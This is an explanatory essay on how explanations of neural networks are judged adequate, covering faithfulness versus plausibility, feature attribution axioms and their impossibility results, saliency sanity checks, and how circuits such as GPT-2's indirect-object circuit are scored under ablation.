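# What makes an explanation of a neural network's behaviour adequate, and when it is too permissive

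## What an explanation of a network claims, and how it can claim too little

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, puts it through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, and returns an output, such as a category or a probability for the next word. Engineers choose the layout of those steps, but an automatic training procedure sets the numbers, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. So the people who build a network usually cannot say how it produces its outputs, which is what the research field of interpretability tries to find out.

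Researchers explain neural networks in quite different ways, and they disagree about what an explanation has to achieve before anyone should accept it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness or usefulness among the field's open problems. Every proposed standard risks being too permissive. An explanation is permissive when it is compatible with so many different behaviours or mechanisms that it rules out little, and a test is permissive when false or empty explanations also pass it.

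### Inside a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. After training they stay the same whatever the input. The numbers that the network computes on the way from one particular input to its output are its activations, and these change with the input. One complete run from input to output is a forward pass. Here is a network small enough to print, with two input bits, a and b, and two hidden units between input and output:

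$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

The weights are the multipliers (1 for each input bit, then 1 and −2) and the offset of −1. The four possible forward passes give these activations:

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when the two bits differ, a function that logicians call XOR, for "exclusive or".

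Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights arranged in a design called the transformer. Its main components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At any layer, the total is the encoded input plus what the components have added so far, so it makes sense to talk about the contribution of one head.

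A researcher can also overwrite an activation during a forward pass and let the run continue. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input to see what changes. Setting h₂ to zero in the small network changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2. If anything above one half counts as a 1, the network now computes OR instead of XOR, so h₂ made the output 0 when both bits are 1.

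An interchange intervention is more targeted: the researcher runs the network on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value it has on another. When the aim is to locate a component, the usual name is activation patching. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a text in which the word A was followed by B and A has just appeared again, so that the network ought to predict B. A corrupted version of the text lacks the earlier pair. The researcher copies chosen activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and measures how much of the prediction comes back:

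$$\rho=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here m is some measure of the behaviour, such as how much the network favours B over a wrong word. The score is near 1 when the copied activations restore most of the behaviour and near 0 when they restore almost none.

Both operations can give misleading results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later components partly compensate when researchers ablate attention heads, and that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. A small effect therefore does not prove that the ablated component contributed nothing. Interventions can also push a network into states it never normally enters. For example, copying h₂ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) makes the small network return −1, which no ordinary input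 produces.

### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. For a network that has classified a film review as negative, the attribution might be a heat map that highlights "dull" strongly and "the" hardly at all. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that such a map is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and that researchers can test it by erasing the highlighted words.

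A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which handles the A-B-A pattern above. One part matches the repeated word A, and another part copies the word that followed it last time.

Sometimes a researcher also names the algorithm. Zhao discusses networks that learn addition modulo a prime number, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. These networks can learn to represent numbers by sines and cosines, in effect as positions around the clock, and to add them using the formulas for adding angles. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the two parts of such an explanation the "what" (the algorithm) and the "where" (its location in the network). For example, a researcher who claims that a vision network recognises rectangles by finding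 edges, then right angles, then checking that there are four of them, must also say which activations represent "right angle here".

Finally, some explanations are verbal labels. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron (a single hidden unit) whose activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Turning it up or down shifts the output towards or away from blue-related words, so "blue" is a fair label. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often label patterns spread over many neurons instead.

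Every kind of explanation is about some behaviour, meaning what a network outputs on a stated set of inputs. Zhao notes that an account of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not automatically explain how it answers factual questions.

### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Having the whole network on disk does not give a researcher an understanding of it, so an explanation is still needed. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly repeatable, and a researcher can intervene anywhere to arbitrary precision. They compare this to a physicist with perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and the power to move each atom at will.

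A researcher who has all of a network's weights can find its output for any input by running it. But this does not explain why the network produces those outputs or what the different cases have in common. To explain that, the researcher needs meaningful intermediate quantities. Individual neurons are often the wrong ones, since a single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the quantities researchers need to subatomic particles, which theorists have to posit before looking for them.

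### Faithful, or merely convincing

Someone who proposes such quantities can be wrong about them and still be persuasive. The best-known statement of this problem in language processing comes from Jacovi and Goldberg. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They credit the distinction to Herman in 2017 and to Wiegreffe and Pinter in 2019. They complained that researchers kept conflating the two.

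Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge believes a false account of the model, which may be worse than having no explanation. They conclude that people's opinion of how good an explanation looks should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Anyone who could assess faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

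They also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful. Because it approximates the model, it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They want faithfulness to be judged by degree instead of yes or no. That seems right, but someone then has to decide how much mismatch is acceptable, a difficulty that a yes-or-no standard hides. If the allowance is generous enough, explanations with almost no content will qualify.

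### Counting what a claim leaves open

In a small enough case, we can calculate exactly how little information an explanation gives. A function of two bits has four possible inputs and gives 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Suppose a black box computes one of them, and all 16 are equally likely. After a claim about the box, the remaining uncertainty in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions consistent with that claim.

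| Claim about the box | Functions left | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| It computes some function of the inputs | 16 | 4 |
| It depends on the first bit | 12 | about 3.6 |
| It depends on the first bit alone | 2 | 1 |
| It computes XOR | 1 | 0 |

If the box computes XOR, the first two claims are true but not very informative. "It depends on the first bit" removes less than half a bit of the four bits of uncertainty about which function the box computes, even though it sounds like a finding.

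Larger inputs make this worse. With ten input bits there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, of which only 2⁵¹² ignore the first bit, so learning that a box depends on its first bit rules out almost none of them. The claim that a box ignores its first bit is far stronger. It leaves four functions in the two-bit case, and with ten bits it cuts the uncertainty from 1,024 bits to 512. How much a claim should rule out depends on how it will be used. An auditor who only wants to know whether a lending model uses postcodes needs nothing more detailed than the claim that it ignores them.

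Zero bits in the last row means that the outputs are settled, but not how the network computes them. One recipe for XOR is "at least one of the bits, but not both". Another is "a without b, or b without a". The small network above follows the first: h₁ is above zero when at least one bit is 1, and h₂ is above zero only when both are. The second recipe needs an intermediate quantity that differs between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither hidden unit does. A network that adds the hidden units max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) would follow the second recipe. The two networks are extensionally equivalent, which means that they give the same outputs on the same inputs, whatever their inner steps.

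Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's as well. "A without b, or b without a" matches every output of the printed network but is wrong about how the network works. It is also a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption without defending it.

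### Where the looseness comes in

People use "too permissive" for at least three different faults, and the cures differ.

Sometimes the content of an explanation is too broad. "It depends on the first bit" is the clearest example, and much published evidence supports claims of about that strength. Hu and colleagues warn that ablation can show that a component is causally relevant without showing its causal role, because the same effect fits several accounts of what the component does. Showing that some information can be recovered from a network's activations supports an even weaker claim, since the network may not use that information. Verbal labels can also be too broad, as when a label fits half the neurons in a layer. Making an explanation more specific fixes this, but also increases the risk that it is wrong.

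A lenient test can pass an explanation that is specific but false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right, and their decisions improve. An experimenter who scores explanations by users' performance would pass this system, although its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The problem also occurs in practice. Hu and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps (heat maps over images) showed compelling structure but were only weakly related to the model's computation. One remedy is a randomised control, in which the researcher repeats the analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism, usually one with random weights. If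 that network passes too, passing the test is very little evidence for the explanation.

To claim that a network implements a given algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. They normally restrict this map to linear functions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without any such restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, one can map any network to any algorithm perfectly. Researchers usually score a map by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent on this score with language models that had random weights, using a task that requires working out who received something in a sentence.

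Each of those explanations is precise and passes a test that looks demanding. The problem is that the claimant can choose among them afterwards. Suppose the claim about the two-bit box is "it computes XOR, once you decode the output properly", and the claimant may pick the decoder later. If the decoder may only swap 0 and 1, the claim fits two functions. If it may also use the inputs, it can compute XOR by itself, and the claim fits all 16. "It computes XOR" alone left zero bits of uncertainty in the table, but with this decoder it leaves four. Making the claim more specific would not help, and more interventions of the same kind would not help much. The decoder has to be restricted before anyone looks at the results.

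An explanation can also fail by being too detailed. A truth table explains a function of two bits well, since it has only four rows. For twenty bits it has 1,048,576 rows, which specify every output but don't help anyone understand the function. A complete trace of a forward pass has much the same problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but add that a zip file is also a compression and gives no more insight than the original. They also observe that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise along with the signal. Zhao notes that circuits can be faithful and still too large for anyone to understand. Researchers who guard against permissiveness by demanding ever more detail therefore end up reproducing the network instead of explaining it.

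### Six views and three disputes

Researchers use different standards to judge whether an explanation is adequate. In work on feature attribution, an explanation should attribute the network's output to the right inputs, and researchers propose axioms and tests for this. Circuit researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour persists. A stricter standard is that the network's internal states must match the steps of a stated algorithm, and causal scrubbing is one way to check this. Others give the explanation to a reader, human or machine, and measure how well that reader predicts the network's behaviour. On the compression view, a good explanation shortens a description of the network's behaviour or a proof about it. Others judge an explanation by the virtues that philosophers look for in scientific explanations, such as simplicity and scope, and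 by whether it is useful in practice.

The views differ on three questions, one of which is whether a network can have many incompatible explanations that all pass testing. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on XOR and found that two incompatible algorithms both fitted it perfectly by the usual causal test.

Another question is whether one explanation can fit any network, as the theorem of Sutter and colleagues suggests, and how much that matters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a recipe for controlling a network through any algorithm one chooses. It attributes the feeling that something is missing to what people expect of a *good* explanation.

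An explanation that passes its tests may still not predict behaviour on new inputs. Zhao warns that a circuit can work on one part of a benchmark and fail elsewhere.

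## Credit to the right inputs: axioms and tests for feature attribution

Usually nobody knows in advance how much credit each input feature deserves for an output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms, rules that any fair division of credit should obey. They had given up on experiments because, when an attribution looked wrong, no test they could think of showed whether the fault lay with the method, the network, or the odd inputs that the test itself created.

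On this view, an attribution is adequate if the method that produced it satisfies a set of axioms. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a heat map, so it avoids the confusion between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised. It also looks strict, because the right set of axioms rules out every method but one.

### Dividing the credit

The axioms come from economics, where parties who share a service have to split the bill. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, is one way to do it. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i then gets

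$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when feature i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Features that have not yet been added usually take their values from a baseline, a reference input such as a black image.

The small XOR network outputs 0 for both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If a is changed from 0 to 1 first, the output rises to 1, and changing b then returns it to 0, so a gets +1 and b gets −1. In the other order, the credits are reversed. Each input's average credit over the two orders is therefore zero, although changing either bit alone would flip the output.

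Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and averages the slope of the output F along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Each feature gets its average slope times the distance it moved. The rules that these methods obey are short enough to list.

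| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. |
| Sum-to-output | The attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. |
| Linearity | If one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Symmetry | Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values, in the input and in the baseline, get equal credit. |
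| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets some credit. |
| Implementation invariance | Extensionally equivalent networks get the same attributions. |

The sum-to-output axiom matters most for what follows. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defends it as a full accounting of the change in output, so a reader can treat each attribution as a share of that change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the axiom gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. The axiom is appealing when the output is a sum of money. If a network sets an insurance premium, an example Sundararajan and colleagues use, the customer will want the shares to add up to the premium.

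Using the slope alone to attribute an output to its inputs violates the sensitivity axiom. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. Its slope at x = 2 is zero, so attribution by slope gives x no credit there, even though x alone produced the output.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that only the Shapley value satisfies all four of the dummy, symmetry, linearity and sum-to-output axioms. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a similar theorem directly for models, using restricted versions of some of the axioms. Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only method that respects symmetry among those that add up slopes along a single path from baseline to input. The two methods can give different attributions for the same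 function. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

Implementation invariance also restricts attributions to describing the function a network computes, not the mechanism it uses. Two networks that compute XOR in different ways must get identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues think this is right, since training may settle on either set of weights by chance.

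### The choice of baseline

Suppose the XOR network gets the input (1, 0) and returns 1. Here are the Shapley values for each possible baseline:

| Baseline (a, b) | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all four | ¼ | ¼ |

Every row satisfies the axioms. Compared with (0, 0), the output is 1 because a is on, and compared with (1, 1), it is 1 because b is off. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, but that doesn't help here, because both baselines have an output of exactly zero and lead to opposite attributions.

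Images have the same problem. A feature whose value equals the baseline gets no credit from either method. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always score zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

"Absent" can also be defined without a single baseline. The original definition of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, takes v(S) to be the average output over data that agree with the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this can credit features the model never uses. In their example, the output is y², which doesn't depend on x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, with (5, 5) as a rare exception. For the input (5, 5) the output is 25 against an average of about 2.5, and x and y each get about 11.25 in credit, because in this data x = 5 implies y = 5. In a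 real dataset of 442 diabetes patients, their linear model used only three of ten features, but the other seven also got non-zero credit. Someone auditing a model for its use of a protected characteristic could easily mistake such credit for evidence that the model uses it.

Sundararajan and Najmi's conclusion that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless is a little too strong, because the theorem does single out one attribution once someone has fixed the value function v. But the axioms don't help to fix v, and the attribution can depend on it completely. This freedom to choose matters most when the person choosing has an interest in the outcome. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, reported a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg made this point about companies that must explain a refused loan. Attribution methods differ so much that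 a lender can find an explanation that is faithful by some definition but hides what matters, just as a researcher can choose a decoder after seeing the results.

### Deleting what the map highlights

The most direct test that needs no axioms is deletion, in which an experimenter removes the highest-ranked features and watches how fast the network's score for its answer falls. In an insertion test, the experimenter starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and watches the score recover. Both tests compare the results with those from a random ranking.

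Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop merely because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reduce the problem by filling each hole with a blurred copy of the same region rather than a black square, but the result is still not a natural photograph.

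Retraining removes that objection. The experimenter deletes the highlighted features from all the training images, trains a new network on what remains, and measures the loss of accuracy. The new network is trained on images with holes, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But it is also a different network, and may rely on different features. Suppose that a hospital's watermark and the outline of a tumour both reveal the diagnosis, and the original network used only the watermark. With the watermark deleted, the new network learns to use the outline and stays accurate, so an attribution that correctly highlighted the watermark scores poorly. Retraining measures how much information the features carry about the label, not whether the original network relied on them.

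Some researchers test attributions by comparing them with boxes that people have drawn around the object. This checks whether the network uses the same parts of the image a person would, so an attribution fails if it accurately shows the network using something else. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an image of a cabbage butterfly, where the network used the leaf under the butterfly as well as the butterfly itself.

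### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked the more basic question of whether the map depends on the network at all. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, made the map again for the same image and measured how similar the two maps were. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing anything the network learned.

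They ran the check on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. In Inception v3, they randomised 17 blocks of layers one after another, starting from the output, until no learned weights were left. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images passed 95 per cent, which is only possible by memorising, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

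Maps of plain slopes changed a great deal when parts of the network were randomised, and so did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. It works like the plain slope but drops negative values at each step back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps, also failed. Both failing methods produced images very similar to those of an edge detector, an ordinary image filter that doesn't use a neural network.

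Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions also remained similar. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the shape of the picture remains visible whatever the slopes are, and anyone judging by eye would have accepted a map of a random network.

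Later work has made these verdicts less secure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network's map may well highlight the digit, and a correct map of the trained network should too, so the similarity between the maps is not evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both halves for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

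Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation beat plain slopes and integrated gradients on their deletion test, the reverse of its ranking on the randomisation check. They attribute the conflict partly to how the check scores noise. A method scores well when its maps before and after randomisation have little in common, so a method that produces pure noise gets an excellent score. They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the trained lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark on the map even then.

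Neither paper disputes the principle that a map should depend on the network. An edge detector would still fail Yona and Greenfeld's version of the check, because its output for a given image never changes. The check can therefore expose a method that ignores the network, provided the task is suitable. But noise would still pass, so a pass is weak evidence. Researchers sometimes treat it as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the check on its own method, found low similarity, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

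### One attribution, opposite answers

None of these tests addresses how people actually read an attribution. Most take a positive number to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and zero to mean that the feature does not matter. Both readings can fail for a function of a single feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=4x-3x^2$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Because x is the only feature, the sum-to-output axiom gives it the whole difference, an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is +1, and the slope of g is 4 − 6 = −2. If x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.77. Someone who has only the attribution cannot tell whether a slight increase in x would raise or lower the output.

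It goes wrong in the other direction too. The function h(x) = ½ + |x − ½| equals x for all x ≥ ½, so it behaves exactly like f around x = 1. But h(0) and h(1) are both 1, so its attribution is zero.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this happens in general. It considers a user deciding between two accounts of how the output varies with one feature near x, for example "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both probabilities are for the worst case among the possible networks.

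The theorem covers every method that obeys the sum-to-output axiom and linearity, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet that condition. Under these assumptions, whatever rule the user applies to the attribution,

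$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the network and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with one half for each. The proof generalises f, g and h. Given any behaviour near x and any number, one can change the function somewhere between the neighbourhood and the baseline so that the attribution equals that number. Two networks that behave in opposite ways near x can therefore have the same attribution.

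Bilodeau and colleagues responded in two ways to the objection that this is a worst case and that real networks may be better behaved. First, they studied the family axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, for a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. Second, they ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten trained networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and measured the network's response. Using that response as the correct answer, they checked whether attributions could be used to infer which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the feature mattered at all.

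SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of x sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance, including plain slopes, so those results don't count against SHAP or integrated gradients in particular. Each image feature was also a single pixel, and few people use a heat map to learn about one pixel. The tabular results are more damaging, because people do use Shapley values to make decisions about individual columns. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The XOR network at (1, 1) shows why that inference is unsafe.

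Despite the theorem, attributions are reliable for linear models, and the slope correctly describes sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the network on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for ten pixels of a watermark and a network whose output changes no faster than its input. About 20,000 runs will detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the pixels moves the output by over 1 per cent, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for a whole photograph.

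### Attributions as descriptive statistics

Defenders of attribution can reply that the theorem concerns a question that attributions were never meant to answer. The attribution of 1 for both f and g is correct if it measures how much of the change in output from the baseline is due to x. Whether the output would rise further is a different question, which requires the slope. On this view, the fault lies with users who expect one number to measure both.

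The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot. With one feature, the narrower question needs no attribution method, only subtracting one output from another. With many features, a Shapley value is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features, and probably few people want to know that. It suits the premium example because the shares there have to add up, but shares don't help a patient or loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

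Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a more general account of the problem. They propose that an explanation is a descriptive statistic of a function, just as a mean is of a dataset. It reduces something large to a few numbers, and no single statistic answers every question. A statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between them is clear. For example, the nearest input that gets a different output has an interpretation because it shows what would have to change for the output to differ.

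Axioms are a respectable way to establish an interpretation. Bordt and colleagues compare the approach to Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from requirements on degrees of belief. It is also a good sign when independent definitions turn out to be equivalent, as the definitions of computability did. But the many feature attribution methods meant to measure which features are important give very different results, so they cannot all have captured the same idea. Bordt and colleagues are less charitable than the defenders, because they think most attributions do not answer a clear question.

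They also doubt that benchmarks can help. Statisticians don't compare the mean and the median on a collection of datasets to find out which is better, because they know what each is for. By the same reasoning, a user cannot learn what an attribution means from a ranking of methods by deletion score. They advise using a statistic directly where one already exists for the property in question, as with fairness, instead of trying to infer the answer from attributions.

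*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also treats explanations as statistical estimates. One error it lists is measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about, as happens when someone reads a Shapley value as a slope. On this view, researchers would have to say which questions an explanation is meant to answer, report their uncertainty, and compare the result with the same method's results on randomised networks. The paper also cites evidence that people can construct inputs that change the attribution map arbitrarily without changing the output.

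Even a well-chosen question may have no stable answer if the features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. Completeness here is a property of rankings, not the sum-to-output axiom. The proof relies on the fact that different models can fit the same data equally well. If income and savings carry nearly the same information, one lending model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on savings. A faithful ranking then has to change when the bank replaces one model with the other, even if hardly any customer gets a different decision.

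## Faithfulness under ablation: how circuits are scored

A circuit is a claim about which internal components produce a behaviour, which feature attributions do not show. Researchers test the claim by ablating everything outside the circuit. On this view, a circuit explains a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour on its own, includes every component that helps produce it, and includes no others.

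Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned these demands into numerical measures and applied them to a circuit they had found in GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. That circuit has since become the standard test case for arguments about how to score circuits.

### A circuit for indirect objects

In the unfinished sentence "When Anna and Tom arrived at the office, Tom handed a letter to", the next word should be "Anna", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next word, then converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates,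 the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out this algorithm. Duplicate token heads detect the second "Tom" and pass on the position of the first. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that position to keep the name mover heads from attending to "Tom". The name mover heads then copy the name they do attend to, "Anna", into the output.

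To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's activations, along chosen paths only, with those from a sentence about three unrelated people, and looked for the largest changes in the logit difference. They found two heads that lower the correct name's logit, as well as eight backup heads. When the researchers ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over the copying.

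To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside it with its average activation on sentences that follow the same template but name three different people. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Setting activations to zero instead gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They did not ablate the MLPs. The network cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so the circuit's score depends partly on components that the explanation leaves out.

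### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and let M be the whole network. Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the IOI circuit, the gap is 0.46, or 13 per cent of F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the network's performance.

Backup heads show why this is not enough. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task, and that F is 1 as long as one of them is intact. A circuit consisting of the first alone is perfectly faithful, yet it omits half of the mechanism. Circuit completeness therefore requires the circuit and the network to stay similar when the researcher ablates the same set of components K in both:

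$$\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert\ \text{is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

If K is the first sub-circuit, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, so the circuit's score drops to 0, while the network still scores 1 through the second sub-circuit. The gap of 1 shows that the circuit omits the second sub-circuit.

Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to make a difference, at least after the ablation of some other set K:

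$$\lvert F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert\ \text{is large for some } K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$$

The researcher is again allowed to choose K because of redundancy. When a circuit includes both sub-circuits, removing part of the first has no effect while the second is intact. If the researcher ablates the second beforehand, removing that part does have an effect, which shows that it is not idle.

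Nobody can check completeness for every K, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built one head at a time to maximise the gap. The random sets and the classes gave small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the network's original logit difference, so the circuit failed its hardest test. Every head passed the minimality test, but passing required a change of only 1 per cent in the logit difference.

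They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without the heads that lower the correct name's logit. Its faithfulness gap was about 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would favour the circuit with known omissions. Tests on random sets and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the deliberate search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

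If C is the whole network M, the faithfulness gap is zero, and so is the completeness gap for every K. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the entire network trivially satisfies both criteria, although presenting it as a circuit explains nothing. A faithfulness score is therefore informative only alongside a limit on the circuit's size. The IOI circuit's 87 per cent is interesting because the circuit uses only 1.1 per cent of the network's heads, counting each head separately at each position in the text. The minimality criterion should provide the limit, but a very large circuit could still pass if a 1 per cent effect is enough.

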